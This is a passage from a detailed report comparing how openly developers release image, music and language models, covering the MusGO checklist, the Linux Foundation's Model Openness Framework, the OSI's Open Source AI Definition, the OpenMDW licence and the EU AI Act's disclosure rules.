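Later developers have disclosed less about their data. Stability AI described the training data for SDXL, released in 2023, only as "an internal dataset". Its *Stable Safety* promises open code and model parameters so that researchers can "look under the hood", but does not promise open training data.

Black Forest Labs, which Rombach and several colleagues founded in 2024, licenses networks in the same model differently. When it launched FLUX.2 in November 2025, it offered the "pro" and "flex" versions only through an API. The downloadable version, "dev", has a 32-billion-weight denoising network and a licence that restricts commercial use. The company released the autoencoder under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The text encoder is a model from Mistral. The company did not publish the training images.

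FLUX.2 dev is also a distilled model, trained to imitate the result of guidance in a single prediction instead of two. This makes it faster, but researchers who study it are not studying the original model. In January 2026 the company added smaller versions called "klein". The version with 4 billion weights has the Apache 2.0 licence, and the 9-billion version is for non-commercial use.

In August 2025, Alibaba released Qwen-Image's full denoising network, which has 20 billion weights, under Apache 2.0. The model's technical report gives the rough shares of nature, design, people and synthetic images in the training data, and describes preference training and reinforcement learning. Alibaba did not release the images or the preference pairs.

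Video models have much the same parts, but their autoencoders compress time as well as space. Alibaba published the weights of its video models Wan 2.1 and 2.2 during 2025, then launched Wan 2.5 that September only as an online service. It has not said which videos it used to train Wan. The largest open collections of video come from other organizations. LAION's *News & releases* announces LAION-BVD, a dataset of 13 million hours that developers can use to train new models.

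## Music generators: rewriting the list of parts

Basdevant and colleagues wrote that the list of a model's parts must change with the modality, but they left that work to others. A group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona has adapted the list for music and documented its changes. The result is *MusGO* (Music-Generative Open AI), a checklist for judging how open a music generator is (Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues, 2025).

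### From 14 categories to 13

The group started from a checklist for language models. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) rated 40 of these models as open, partial or closed in each of 14 categories. Five categories cover the code, the base model's data and weights, and the data and weights from instruction tuning. Six cover documentation, and the other three cover the software package, the API and the licence. The European Open Source AI Index grew out of this work.

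Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had already adapted the checklist once, for six image generators. They replaced the two categories for instruction tuning, which most image generators lacked, with watermarking and prompt filtering. Batlle-Roca and colleagues removed the same two categories for music generators without replacing them. They also merged the categories for preprints and peer-reviewed papers, which left 11 in total.

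They then asked researchers in music information retrieval, the study of how computers analyse and organise music, to criticise the draft. The survey ran for eight weeks in November and December 2024 and drew 110 responses. People rated each category's relevance from 1 to 5 and said whether they agreed with its definition of "fully open".

| Category | Median relevance | Agreed | Agreed somewhat | Disagreed |
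|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Training data | 5 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| Model weights | 5 | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Code documentation | 4 | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Software package | 3 | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| API | 3 | 39% | 30% | 31% |

MusGO reports that 71% of the survey's respondents were men, 67% worked in universities and 88% were in Europe or North America. It says this resembles attendance at the field's main conference. But most of the respondents can run code from a repository, and musicians who don't program might well have ranked a usable application above the source code.

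After the survey, the group added a category for the evaluation procedure and another for a web page with sound examples, since a paper can't include audio. It also widened "API" to "user-oriented application", which includes tools for composing and performing, and renamed "architecture" as "training procedure". The final list has eight essential categories, which are source code, training data, model weights, code documentation, training procedure, evaluation procedure, research paper and licence. Each gets one of three possible marks. The five desirable categories are a model card, a datasheet about the training data, a software package, a user-oriented application and the page of sound examples, and these are marked only as present or absent.

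### What the developers of 16 models disclosed

Batlle-Roca and colleagues applied the list to 16 music generators. Training procedure was the most open category, with 11 models fully open and five partly open. Training data was the most closed, and only Stability AI's Stable Audio Open got full marks for it. Eight models came with all their source code and two with some of it. The developers of the other six released neither code nor weights.

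A full mark for training procedure can be little help to someone who wants to use or check a model. Diff-A-Riff, from Sony's research laboratory in Paris and Queen Mary University of London, has a full mark for training procedure, but its developers released neither code nor weights, and its training data counts as closed. Describing a method in a paper is much easier for a developer than publishing the materials behind it.

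The result for training data is more striking because fifteen developers fell short of a lenient standard. MusGO's criteria give the full mark for a detailed description of the data, including its sources and licences, even without the recordings if legal concerns prevent their release. In the release inventory, such data would only be "described".

For ordering the models, the group counts code, data and weights twice:

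score = 100 × [2 × (code + data + weights) + the other five essential marks] / 11

If a partial mark is worth half a point, as in Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's scoring, Stable Audio Open and Meta's MusicGen both get 10 points out of 11, or 91%. MusicGen loses a point for its training data. Stable Audio Open loses half a point for its paper and half for its licence. Ties go to the model with more of the desirable extras, and MusGO's *Openness Leaderboard* puts MusicGen first. Stable Audio Open, the one model whose training data anyone can look up, comes second, apparently because of extras such as packaging and applications.

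The half point for the *Stable Audio Open* paper also looks out of date. The Barcelona group later cited it as a paper at ICASSP 2025, a peer-reviewed conference. A full point would raise the model's score to 95 and put it first. The group says it doesn't intend to reduce openness to a single number, and this example supports its caution.

### Inside Stable Audio Open

Stable Audio Open generates up to 47 seconds of stereo sound from a written prompt. It has three networks, much like those of Stable Diffusion: an autoencoder with 156 million weights, a text encoder with 109 million and a diffusion transformer with 1,057 million (Evans, Parker and colleagues, *Stable Audio Open*, 2024).

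The autoencoder works as an audio codec, which compresses sound and rebuilds it. A 47-second stereo clip at this quality has 44,100 measurements per second in each of two channels, or about 4.1 million numbers. The encoder reduces these to 65,536 numbers, called latents, arranged in 1,024 lists of 64. The diffusion transformer generates new latents from noise, as Stable Diffusion does, but it takes 100 steps and uses the requested length as well as the prompt.

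To train the codec, Stability AI compared the strength of different frequencies in each rebuilt clip and its original over short stretches of time. It also trained five networks, called discriminators, to distinguish rebuilt clips from originals, and adjusted the codec to make the two harder to tell apart. Generating music doesn't require the discriminators, so a developer can easily leave them out of a release, as Meta did with Llama 2's reward models.

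The codec has only 12% of the model's weights but took about 40% of the computing, roughly 14,600 GPU-hours compared with 21,600 for the diffusion transformer. Stability AI released the codec with the rest of the model, but it also works alone. A laboratory building a different generator can therefore start from this codec and avoid much of the computing.

MusicGen uses a different kind of codec, Meta's EnCodec, which produces tokens instead of latents. A codec of this kind has a codebook, a numbered set of lists that it learns in training. If the encoder produces a list *z*, the codec stores only the number of the closest entry:

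token = the *k* for which ‖*z* − *e*ₖ‖² is smallest

Suppose a tiny codebook has the entries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.85, 0.05 and 1.45. The second entry is closest, so the codec stores the number 2, and the decoder receives (1, 0). Real codebooks are much larger, and codecs often use several in sequence, with each one after the first correcting the error left by those before it.

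MusicGen's codec produces tokens, so the model can generate music much as a chatbot generates text, by predicting the next token. The codec does the job of a language model's tokenizer, which the Columbia stack lists under code. But an audio codec is a neural network with its own weights and training data, and without its decoder, MusicGen's output is only a string of numbers. An inventory for music should list the codec separately, but neither the Columbia stack nor MusGO does.

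### Why music is hard to publish, and how Stability AI managed it

A song can have several owners. A record company may own the recording, while the composer and the lyricist, or their publishers, own the music and the words. To publish a training set of commercial songs, a developer would need permission from every owner of every song. Batlle-Roca and colleagues think even revealing what is in such a dataset might require a confidential audit.

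Some developers get permission to train on music. According to *The Artist is Present* (2025), Meta trained MusicGen on about 20,000 hours of music obtained through legal agreements. Permission to train on a recording does not include permission to give copies to the public, so licensed data can be lawful to train on but unavailable to outsiders.

Stability AI instead used recordings that their creators had already released under Creative Commons licences or dedicated to the public domain. It took 472,618 from Freesound, a site for sharing sounds, and 13,874 from the Free Music Archive, about 7,300 hours in total.

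The labels on such sites aren't completely reliable, because anyone can upload a song they don't own. For Freesound, Stability AI ran a program that flagged recordings with at least 30 seconds of apparent music, sent these to a company that detects copyrighted content, and removed the matches. Most of the removed recordings were of places where copyrighted music was playing in the background. For the Free Music Archive, Stability AI searched a database of copyrighted music for matching details, and people reviewed the possible matches.

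Stability AI's *Stable Audio Open 1.0* model card links to a page that credits every recording. Many Creative Commons licences require credit, so the page meets a legal duty and also shows outsiders what the model was trained on. People still have to download the recordings from the original sites, where uploaders can delete them, as with LAION's images. Unlike most of those images, the recordings have licences that allow others to keep and share copies.

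Publishing the list also lets other people check whether the model copies its training recordings. Evans and colleagues checked for this by comparing generated clips with the recordings and listening to the 50 closest matches. They tested prompts linked to recordings that appeared more than once, which models are more likely to memorise, and 11,000 random prompts. They found no copies beyond similar versions of simple sounds, such as a storm. This is not strong evidence, because they were testing their own model, but outsiders can repeat the test.

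The choice of data limited the quality of the model's music. Only 970 of the 7,300 hours came from the music archive, and the most common Freesound tags include "single-note" and "field-recording". On a measure of how closely generated music resembles real music, where lower is better, Stable Audio Open scored 96.5. Stability AI's own Stable Audio 2.0, which has a similar design but different training data and a different text encoder, scored 71.3. MusicGen scored 190.5, though it did slightly better than Stable Audio Open on another measure. Evans and colleagues conclude that their model is not competitive with the best music generators, and recommend it more for sound effects.

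| Sub-component | Mark | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | Released | A full list, with the files on two public sites |
| Prompts paired with the recordings | Described only | Rules for making them from titles, tags and descriptions |
| Training code | Released | Stability AI's stable-audio-tools |
| Evaluation code | Released | A public repository |
| Codec and diffusion transformer weights | Released with conditions | Files under Stability AI's licence |
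| Text encoder weights | Released | T5-base, an existing Google model |
| Discriminators | Described only | Their number, type and learning rate |
| Preference data and reward model | Never made | |

*PoDAR* (2026), a paper that reuses the training code, lists the code under the permissive MIT licence. The weights are free for non-commercial use and for businesses with annual revenue of up to $1 million, according to Stability AI's *Stable Audio Open* summary.

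Evans and colleagues write that they trained the model only on Creative Commons audio. This is accurate, but it doesn't cover the text encoder, which Google had trained earlier on text. MusGO's table can't show this difference because it has only one mark for training data and one for weights.

### Is a user application part of a model?

A user-oriented application is not part of a model in the Columbia sense, because it belongs to the product built on top of the model. Only three of MusGO's 13 categories (code, data and weights) are components. Seven are kinds of documentation, one is the licence, and the other two, the package and the application, are ways of delivering the model. When the group adapted the checklist to music, it changed what developers should document and how people can use a model, but it added no musical component such as a codec.

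MusGO is therefore better as a scorecard than as a list of parts. Keeping it coarse makes sense because the 16 models have very different designs, and if it had a line for every network, some lines would not apply to some models. The list is also easy to reuse. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) report in a news item about *MusGO* that building on it allowed the European index to double its coverage of audio models.

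Members of the Barcelona group have since moved practical questions into a separate framework. *MusGU+* (Ibáñez-Martínez, Serra and colleagues, 2026) rates ten music systems on how easily musicians can adapt, use and control them, with 15 criteria that include interfaces and hardware requirements. This is tidier, and it changes which models look best. RAVE, from the French research institute IRCAM, is ninth on the openness leaderboard, and its training data counts as closed, but it is among the strongest systems on all three of the new measures. Musicians can play it live and train it on a small collection of their own recordings, and those who train it themselves have little reason to care what data IRCAM used.

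### Music models in 2026

In June 2026 the openness leaderboard still had the same 16 models and did not include newer open-weight generators such as YuE, DiffRhythm 2 and ACE-Step 1.5. ACE-Step 1.5 combines a language model with a diffusion model, so an inventory of its parts would need a line for each.

Stability AI's own successor shows that MusGO also needs to restore a distinction it dropped. Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Audio 3*, describe a base model and a post-trained one. The base model learns from mixtures of a real recording's latents, *x*, and noise, *ε*:

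*z* = (1 − *t*) × *x* + *t* × *ε*

The amount of noise, *t*, runs from 0 to 1. The network predicts *v* = *ε* − *x*, and subtracting *t* × *v* from *z* gives an estimate of the clean sound. If *x* is 2, *ε* is −1 and *t* is 0.5, then *z* is 0.5 and *v* is −3, so the estimate is 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2, which equals *x*. A perfect prediction would recover the sound in one step. But many sounds could fit the same noisy mixture, and the network's estimate is a blurred average of them, so Stability AI runs the base model for 50 steps.

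Post-training reduces this to eight. Stability AI first trained a copy of the model to produce the base model's finished result directly, then used a discriminator to push its output towards real recordings. Another network scored how well the sound matched the prompt, much as a reward model would. MusGO has a single category for the weights of the "production-ready model", so a developer could withhold the base weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and still get full marks.

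Stability AI released the small and medium versions of Stable Audio 3, with the training code, but withheld the large one. It trained the medium and large versions on the same Freesound recordings as before, plus 806,284 licensed from AudioSparx, a commercial library. Under MusGO's criteria, this data could be partly or fully open, depending on how much detail a full description requires. But the company's list of credits covers only the Freesound recordings, so outsiders clearly have less information about the training data than before.

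The best-known music generators are commercial services that disclose even less. *The Artist is Present* describes Suno and Udio as two of the most capable, and reports that neither company has published comprehensive details of its training data or licences. Record companies sued both for copyright infringement in 2024. To find out whether a particular musician's work was used to train these models, researchers have to look for traces of it in the songs the models generate.

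## Two open source definitions applied to the same releases

A release inventory lists what a developer published, but it doesn't establish whether the release counts as open. Two sets of rules can be used to decide that. Under the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, a release falls into one of three classes or none. Under the Open Source AI Definition, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a release either qualifies or doesn't. An early draft of the definition took its checklist from the framework, but the two still lead to different results for DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron.

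### The framework: 17 components in three classes

Some companies market a model as open while restricting or withholding much of it, a practice known as openwashing. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the problem to people using "open" to describe both how much a developer released and how freely others may use it. The paper uses "completeness" for which parts of the model are available, and "openness" for whether those parts have licences that let anyone use, change and share them. A whole pipeline released for research use only would be complete but not open, while weights released alone under a permissive licence would be open but very incomplete.

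The framework has 17 components, and each class includes everything in the classes below it.

| Class | Components it adds |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card and, optionally, sample outputs |
| II, Open Tooling | Training code, inference code, evaluation code, evaluation data, supporting libraries and tools |
| I, Open Science | Research paper, datasets, data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints and, optionally, metadata |

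The classes therefore rank releases by completeness, but openness is a yes-or-no requirement. A release whose final weights have a restrictive licence gets no class, however much else the developer published. White and colleagues call BLOOM "source-available" because its licence forbids certain uses, while EleutherAI's GPT-J, released under the Apache 2.0 licence, counts as open.

Datasets are an exception, since a developer can reach Class I with data under any licence or none. The exception is practical because no developer could license billions of web pages that other people wrote. White and colleagues contradict it in their limitations section, where they write that data must have an open licence, but their list of accepted licences and their definition of the dataset component both allow any terms.

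Developers classify their own models with the Model Openness Tool, a free website, and other people can dispute the result. No model rated with the tool had reached Class I as of June 2024, according to *Linux Foundation tool reveals the truth about "open" AI models* (Fay, 2024). Some of the written requirements are stricter than anyone is likely to be in practice. Even Class III requires the final optimizer state (the working values that training code keeps for each weight), if there is one. Developers seldom publish this file, so a literal reading would probably exclude most open-weight models.

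### The definition: four freedoms and what they require

The OSI released version 1.0 of its definition on 28 October 2024, after a process that BigDATAwire (2024) reports had taken two years. Under the Open Source Initiative's text, people must be free to use an AI system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it, all without asking permission. They must also get the "preferred form" for modifying it. In ordinary software that means the source code. For a system that learns from data, it means:

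- the complete code used to process the data and to train and run the system, under licences the OSI has approved
- the weights and other parameters, under terms the OSI has approved
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

Data information must describe all the training data, including where they came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. The developer must also list the data that are publicly available or that others can get from a third party, even for a fee, and explain where to find them.

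*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes the definition as a rule for AI systems and the framework as a rule for models. The OSI applies the same requirements to a system, a model or a set of weights, so this difference matters less than it seems. Weights released on their own are not "open source weights" under the definition, whatever their licence.

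The Open Source Initiative's explanation of the definition is stricter than the definition itself. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share "open" data, which anyone may copy and pass on. They must explain where to get "public" and "obtainable" data, and describe "unshareable" data in detail. The definition only requires developers to describe and list their data, not to share any. A developer that made its own puzzles for training and could lawfully publish them, but didn't, might therefore meet the definition but not the stricter requirements in the explanation.

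The Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition does not match any of the framework's classes. It requires data-processing code, which the framework requires only in Class I, but not a model card, data card or evaluation results, which the framework requires even in Class III. The OSI's draft 0.0.7, which was based on the framework's checklist, had already made most of this documentation optional, along with the training datasets. A developer could meet the OSI definition without qualifying for any class, though writing the missing documents would take little work.

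### The verdicts on four releases

Two of the verdicts in this table are published. Smith and colleagues report that R1 was in Class III in January 2025, and OSI volunteers testing the OSI's definition found that Llama 2 did not comply. The OSI stresses that these tests were "not certifications", and it does not review individual models. The other verdicts are unofficial and come from applying the two definitions to the release inventories.

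| Part | Framework | OSI definition | Llama 2 | DeepSeek-R1 | Nemotron | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and final weights | Class III | Required | Restrictive licence | Yes | Yes, but OSI approval of the licence is pending | Yes |
| Reports, cards and test results | Class III | Not required | Restrictive licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inference code | Class II | Required | Restrictive licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
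| Training code | Class II | Required | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation code and data | Class II | Testing code only | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data-processing code | Class I | Required | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Training data | Class I: the data | Description and sources | Neither | Neither | Neither in full | Both |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Class I | Optional | No | No | No | Yes |
| Framework verdict | | | No class | Class III (published) | Class II for Ultra and the 3.5 models | Class I |
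| OSI verdict | | | Fails (published) | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Llama 2 fails both definitions, but meeting each one would take different changes. Reissuing the same files under the Apache 2.0 licence would probably be enough to put Llama 2 in Class III. It would still fail the OSI's definition, because Meta withheld the pre-training code and the list of data sources. By contrast, the OSI thinks BLOOM would probably pass if its licence changed.

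The two sets of rules classify R1 differently because they cover different uses. Class III is a fair description because people have what they need to run R1, adapt it or sell a product based on it. The OSI also wants people to be able to rebuild the system, which would require DeepSeek's training code, data-processing code and a full account of its data. The European Open Source AI Index takes the stricter view and calls DeepSeek's model "at best" an open-weight one.

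Nemotron reaches Class II because NVIDIA published its training and evaluation code. The 12 trillion tokens of published pre-training data don't affect this result, because Class II doesn't require data. To reach Class I, NVIDIA would also have to release the private datasets, the missing Crawl++ category and the intermediate checkpoints. Its strict agreement for the web text might not be an obstacle, because the framework accepts data under any licence. Accepting any licence is a weakness in the framework, since NVIDIA's agreement rules out much of the research that Class I is meant to allow.

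Under the OSI's definition, Nemotron's main problem is that NVIDIA gives little more than names for some of its private datasets. NVIDIA could come much closer to meeting the definition by describing those datasets properly, without releasing another file. The OSI's explanation would probably also require NVIDIA to publish any of them it could lawfully share.

The verdict on Nemotron covers only Ultra and the 3.5 models because Nano and Super are under NVIDIA's own licence, which is not on the framework's list. A summary on NVIDIA's open source site ticks weights, data, recipes and evaluations for the whole Nemotron 3 family and lists one permissive licence beside them. A reader could easily conclude that this licence also covers the web text.

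Olmo 3 does best under both definitions, and an earlier OLMo passed the OSI's tests in 2024. The OLMo family also came first, with a score of 89, when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched an openness index that awards partial credit. *Openness Index V1.0* marks licences from 0 to 3, giving 3 to Olmo 3, 2 to an older Nemotron model and 1 to Llama 2, which allows commercial use but requires attribution. A business choosing a model may find Llama 2's one point more informative than its lack of a classification under the framework.

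### Reward models and environments

Both texts date from 2024, and neither mentions reward models. The framework counts preference data as part of the datasets, so a developer can withhold it and still reach Class II. It treats reinforcement learning code as training code and lists "simulation environments" among supporting tools. It has no place for a reward model's weights, because its two entries for weights cover only the model being released. White and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not fully suit reinforcement learning.

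The OSI's definition doesn't mention preference data or environments. Preference data are training data, so a developer must describe them and explain how people labelled them. Meta's summary of its instructions to annotators probably wouldn't be detailed enough. A verifier is code used in training, so the developer must publish it. But a reward model is not code or a dataset, and its weights are not the finished chatbot's parameters. The definition would require DeepSeek to publish the program that checked R1's maths answers, but apparently not require Meta to publish the reward models that served the same purpose for Llama 2.

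The OSI's definition also splits environments into code and data. For NVIDIA's simulated office, it would require the code for the tools and the verifier, and a description of the 690 tasks, which count as data. If an environment uses another model as a judge, as some of NVIDIA's do, it is unclear whether the developer has to supply that model. The OSI could clarify this by adding a line about any model whose scores or judgements a developer used in training.

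### Is a description of the data enough?

The most disputed part of the definition has been that it lets developers describe some training data instead of publishing them. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* acknowledges a "heated debate" during drafting.

The OSI's case is strongest for data that nobody can legally publish. For example, a hospital that trained a diagnostic model on its patients' records could not release those records. But a second hospital with the code and a detailed description of the data could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records and retrain the model. The OSI wants open source AI to be possible in medicine, and requiring developers to release all the training data would prevent that.

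Web text raises a milder version of the same problem. A law may permit training on a page but not distributing copies of it, and countries differ on what is in the public domain. The OSI argues that if only models trained on open data could qualify, open source AI would be confined to a tiny niche while closed developers trained on everything else. Barker (2024), who criticised the definition, agreed that requiring developers to share all the data under an open licence would exclude every large language model. Ai2 has since released data on this scale with Olmo 3, but it can't license the underlying text, so Barker's point still holds for a rule that also requires an open licence.

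Supporters also point to a precedent in software. An article on All Things Open compares data information with an exception in the GNU General Public License, a widely used open source licence, that lets developers leave out components that normally come with the operating system. The comparison is weak because a user who needs those components already has them or can get them, whereas nobody outside the company has its private data.

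The best argument for requiring the training data itself is that a description limits the freedom to study a system, because it contains only what the developer knows and thinks worth mentioning. Even an honest and detailed description of LAION-5B would have left out the illegal images, because LAION did not know about them. Ai2 would not have thought to mention the fan fiction prompts that Goodfire found in Olmo 3's preference data. Smith and colleagues report that some critics also compare training data with source code.

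A description is also difficult to check. The proper test of whether a skilled person could build an equivalent system from it is to have one try, which would cost millions of dollars for a large model. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* reports that Peter Zaitsev, the founder of the database company Percona, objected to the classes of "obtainable" and "unshareable" data. These classes leave a lot to the developer's judgement. A company that wants to keep its data private has a reason to call them unshareable, and the OSI does not review models to check whether they are.

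Critics disliked how the OSI developed its definition as well as the definition itself. The OSI says that volunteer groups judged the training and data-processing code more important for modifying a system than the data. Sam transcribed all 18 of the OSI's online meetings on the definition and argued in *The Missing Third Leg* that the OSI had excluded training data by design.

If an open source definition required the data, a model might stop being open source even though its developer had changed nothing. In a discussion on the OSI's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, one participant asked what would happen to a model's status if a court ordered its dataset offline.

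Code and a good description of the training data are often enough for modifying a model, but they aren't enough for studying one, and the OSI's definition requires both freedoms. The framework handles this better because a release can qualify for Class II without its data, while Class I requires developers to publish the data. The OSI could similarly keep its present rule and add a separate label for systems whose data anyone can inspect.

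The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has not yet changed the rule. Stefano Maffulli, who led the OSI at the time, called version 1.0 "a starting point", and Joomla Community Magazine reported a plan to update it by the last quarter of 2026. The magazine also recorded the opposite complaint, that the definition is too restrictive because no major commercial release meets it. Maffulli and a colleague reviewed the definition's first ten months at a conference in Amsterdam, according to the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). The OSI's *Open Source AI Salon*, a working session on how to apply the definition, was set for 21 October 2026. On 1 December the menu on the OSI's *ATO 2026* (2026) page still listed version 1.0.

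*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), recommends the framework for judging how open an AI system is when it is considered for the label "digital public good", which is given to open technology that serves development goals. No AI system has received the label so far.

### Licences for weights, and one licence for everything

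White and colleagues treat the architecture as software and the weights as data, as Basdevant and colleagues do, and conclude that software licences suit weights badly. Most permissive software licences don't mention data or explain whether people may modify and redistribute weights. White and colleagues worry that a developer could wait until many companies depended on its weights and then demand royalties, though they call this an untested "legal gray area".

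The framework recommends an OSI-approved licence for code, an open data licence such as CDLA-Permissive-2.0 for weights and datasets, and a Creative Commons licence for documents. It also recommends keeping the architecture and the weights in separate files. But it still accepts software licences for weights. If it didn't, R1, released under the MIT licence, and Olmo 3, released under Apache 2.0, would not qualify for any of its classes.

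The OSI takes no position on whether copyright applies to weights. It requires approved "terms" for them instead of an approved licence, because a licence may turn out to be unnecessary. The developer must still state that the weights are free for everyone to use. Many developers state nothing, and White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence.

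Dolan writes in *For Approval* (2026) that academic researchers who wanted to follow the framework struggled to work out which licence belonged with which files. Dolan works for the Linux Foundation, which in 2025 released OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights), a single licence for the whole package. Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft helped to develop it, according to the foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025).

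OpenMDW covers the "Model Materials", meaning the model's architecture and weights and any data, code and documents that come with them. People may use all of these without restriction under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. If they pass anything on, they must include the licence and any copyright notices. Unlike Llama 2's licence, OpenMDW places no limits on the model's outputs. Users must themselves clear any rights that third parties have in the materials, such as the copyright in a news article in the training data.

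OpenMDW deals only with openness. It applies to whatever the developer chooses to include, so a company can use it for a set of weights and withhold everything else. NVIDIA, for example, uses it for recent Nemotron weights but not for most of its pre-training data.

NVIDIA is by far the licence's largest user. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced version 1.1 and NVIDIA's plan to adopt it for future releases in four model families. In August the licence's own website published a census, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), which counted 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers, excluding copies and conversions by other people. NVIDIA accounted for 30 of the 48. Other users include the language model developers Arcee AI and Poolside, and the Chinese company ByteDance. Some of the releases are reward models, so the licence already covers a part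 that both sets of rules leave out.

The Linux Foundation asked the OSI to approve version 1.1 on 13 August 2026. Much of the discussion has been about a clause that ends a user's rights if they sue anyone for patent or copyright infringement over the materials, unless they were sued first. The clause in version 1.0 covered only patents. Under the new clause, a newspaper that used a Nemotron model and then sued, claiming that the model infringed its copyright, would lose the right to use the model. This could be seen as fair, since the newspaper would be claiming that the model was unlawful, but it would also put pressure on authors and publishers, who are the most likely to have a claim, not to enforce their rights. Dolan replied to critics that the OSI had approved a comparable clause before, in the OCLC Research licence.

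Reviewers have also discussed which standard to apply. Richard Fontana of the software company Red Hat argued, in a message that Dolan quotes, that the OSI should not create a looser test by treating OpenMDW as a special "AI license". The lawyer McCoy Smith answered, in a message quoted in Fontana's *For Approval* (2026), that the OSI judges such licences against both its software definition and its AI definition. The OSI does not appear to have reached a decision. Until it approves the licence, Nemotron's weights do not formally meet the AI definition's requirement for OSI-approved terms, even though the licence is more permissive than many licences that developers call open.

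### Mozilla's sixteen releases

An August analysis in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases "ships the data recipe the OSI definition asks for". The finding does not apply to all open models. Olmo 3 comes with its data and the code that processed them, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium in the report's introduction for releasing a model's weights, data and training code.

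The finding covers the releases Mozilla selected, in a report largely about models such as Kimi K3 that compete with the best closed ones. If the releases had included a fully open model such as Olmo 3, Mozilla would have been applying a stricter test than the OSI's volunteers did when they passed an earlier OLMo model. A note with the analysis adds to the confusion by listing the ten points of the OSI's older definition for software, which has no requirement about training data.

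Mozilla's result is believable as a finding about prominent releases. Artificial Analysis noticed the same pattern in December 2025, when many developers published weights but far fewer published their data or methods, and gave gpt-oss as an example. None of the sixteen releases included a data recipe, but Ai2 and the Swiss consortium have shown that developers can publish the data as well. The result is therefore better evidence of what leading developers choose to do than of what the definition makes possible.

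## The EU AI Act: what must be disclosed when a component stays private

A company can comply with the European Union's AI Act without releasing any part of its model. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which have applied since 2 August 2025, mainly require developers to explain the parts they keep private. Regulators are entitled to a fuller explanation than the public.

The rules cover anyone who puts such a model on the EU market under their own name, including foreign companies and developers who give their models away. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its July 2025 guidelines gives a rough test under which a model counts if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so Olmo 3 7B took about 2.5 × 10²³ and passes.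 The test doesn't mention music, so music generators may fall outside these rules.

People who adapt someone else's model normally have no duties under these rules. They have duties only if their adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and then they have to document only their own changes. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

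### What each group receives

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives developers four duties:

- to keep technical documentation, and give it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- to give documentation to downstream developers, who build the model into their own products
- to have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including respecting opt-outs by copyright owners
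- to publish a summary of the content they used for training

*Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents of the documentation for the authorities, and *Annex XII* (European Commission) lists them for downstream developers.

| Part | The public | Downstream developers | The AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A summary on an official template | Type, origin and curation | The same, plus the number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected them, and checks for bias and unsuitable sources |
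| Code | Nothing | Software versions and instructions for integrating the model | An account of the training method and the reasons for the main design choices |
| Weights | Nothing | The architecture and the number of weights | The architecture and the number of weights |
| Documentation | Nothing further | Intended tasks, usage policy, licence, and input and output formats | Much the same, plus test results, computing and energy use |

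None of the four duties requires a developer to hand over weights, code or a dataset. Customers do receive the architecture and the number of weights, which API-only companies seldom publish, though developers can limit these disclosures to protect trade secrets. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her books can therefore consult only the public summary.

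Neither annex mentions reward models. The closest entry in Annex XI is "what the model is designed to optimise for", which presumably covers a reward model or a verifier. The AI Office could use this entry to ask a company such as Meta how it combines safety and helpfulness scores, but outside researchers couldn't.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have more duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to test these models (including with deliberate attacks), reduce any risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware. They must also document their tests and safety training for the AI Office.

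### The template for training data

The Commission published the form for the public summary on 24 July 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, from the first web page to the last preference pair. The amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

- **Public datasets:** a name and link for each "large" one, meaning any that exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type (text, images and so on) used in training, and a general description of the rest.
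- **Data licensed from copyright owners:** whether the developer has such agreements and for what type of material, but not with whom.
- **Other private datasets:** names if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- **Pages the developer crawled:** the crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
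- **User data:** whether the developer used any, and from which products.
- **Synthetic data:** the names of any models on the market that generated it, and information about other models.
- **Anything else:** a description in words, which covers the work of paid annotators.

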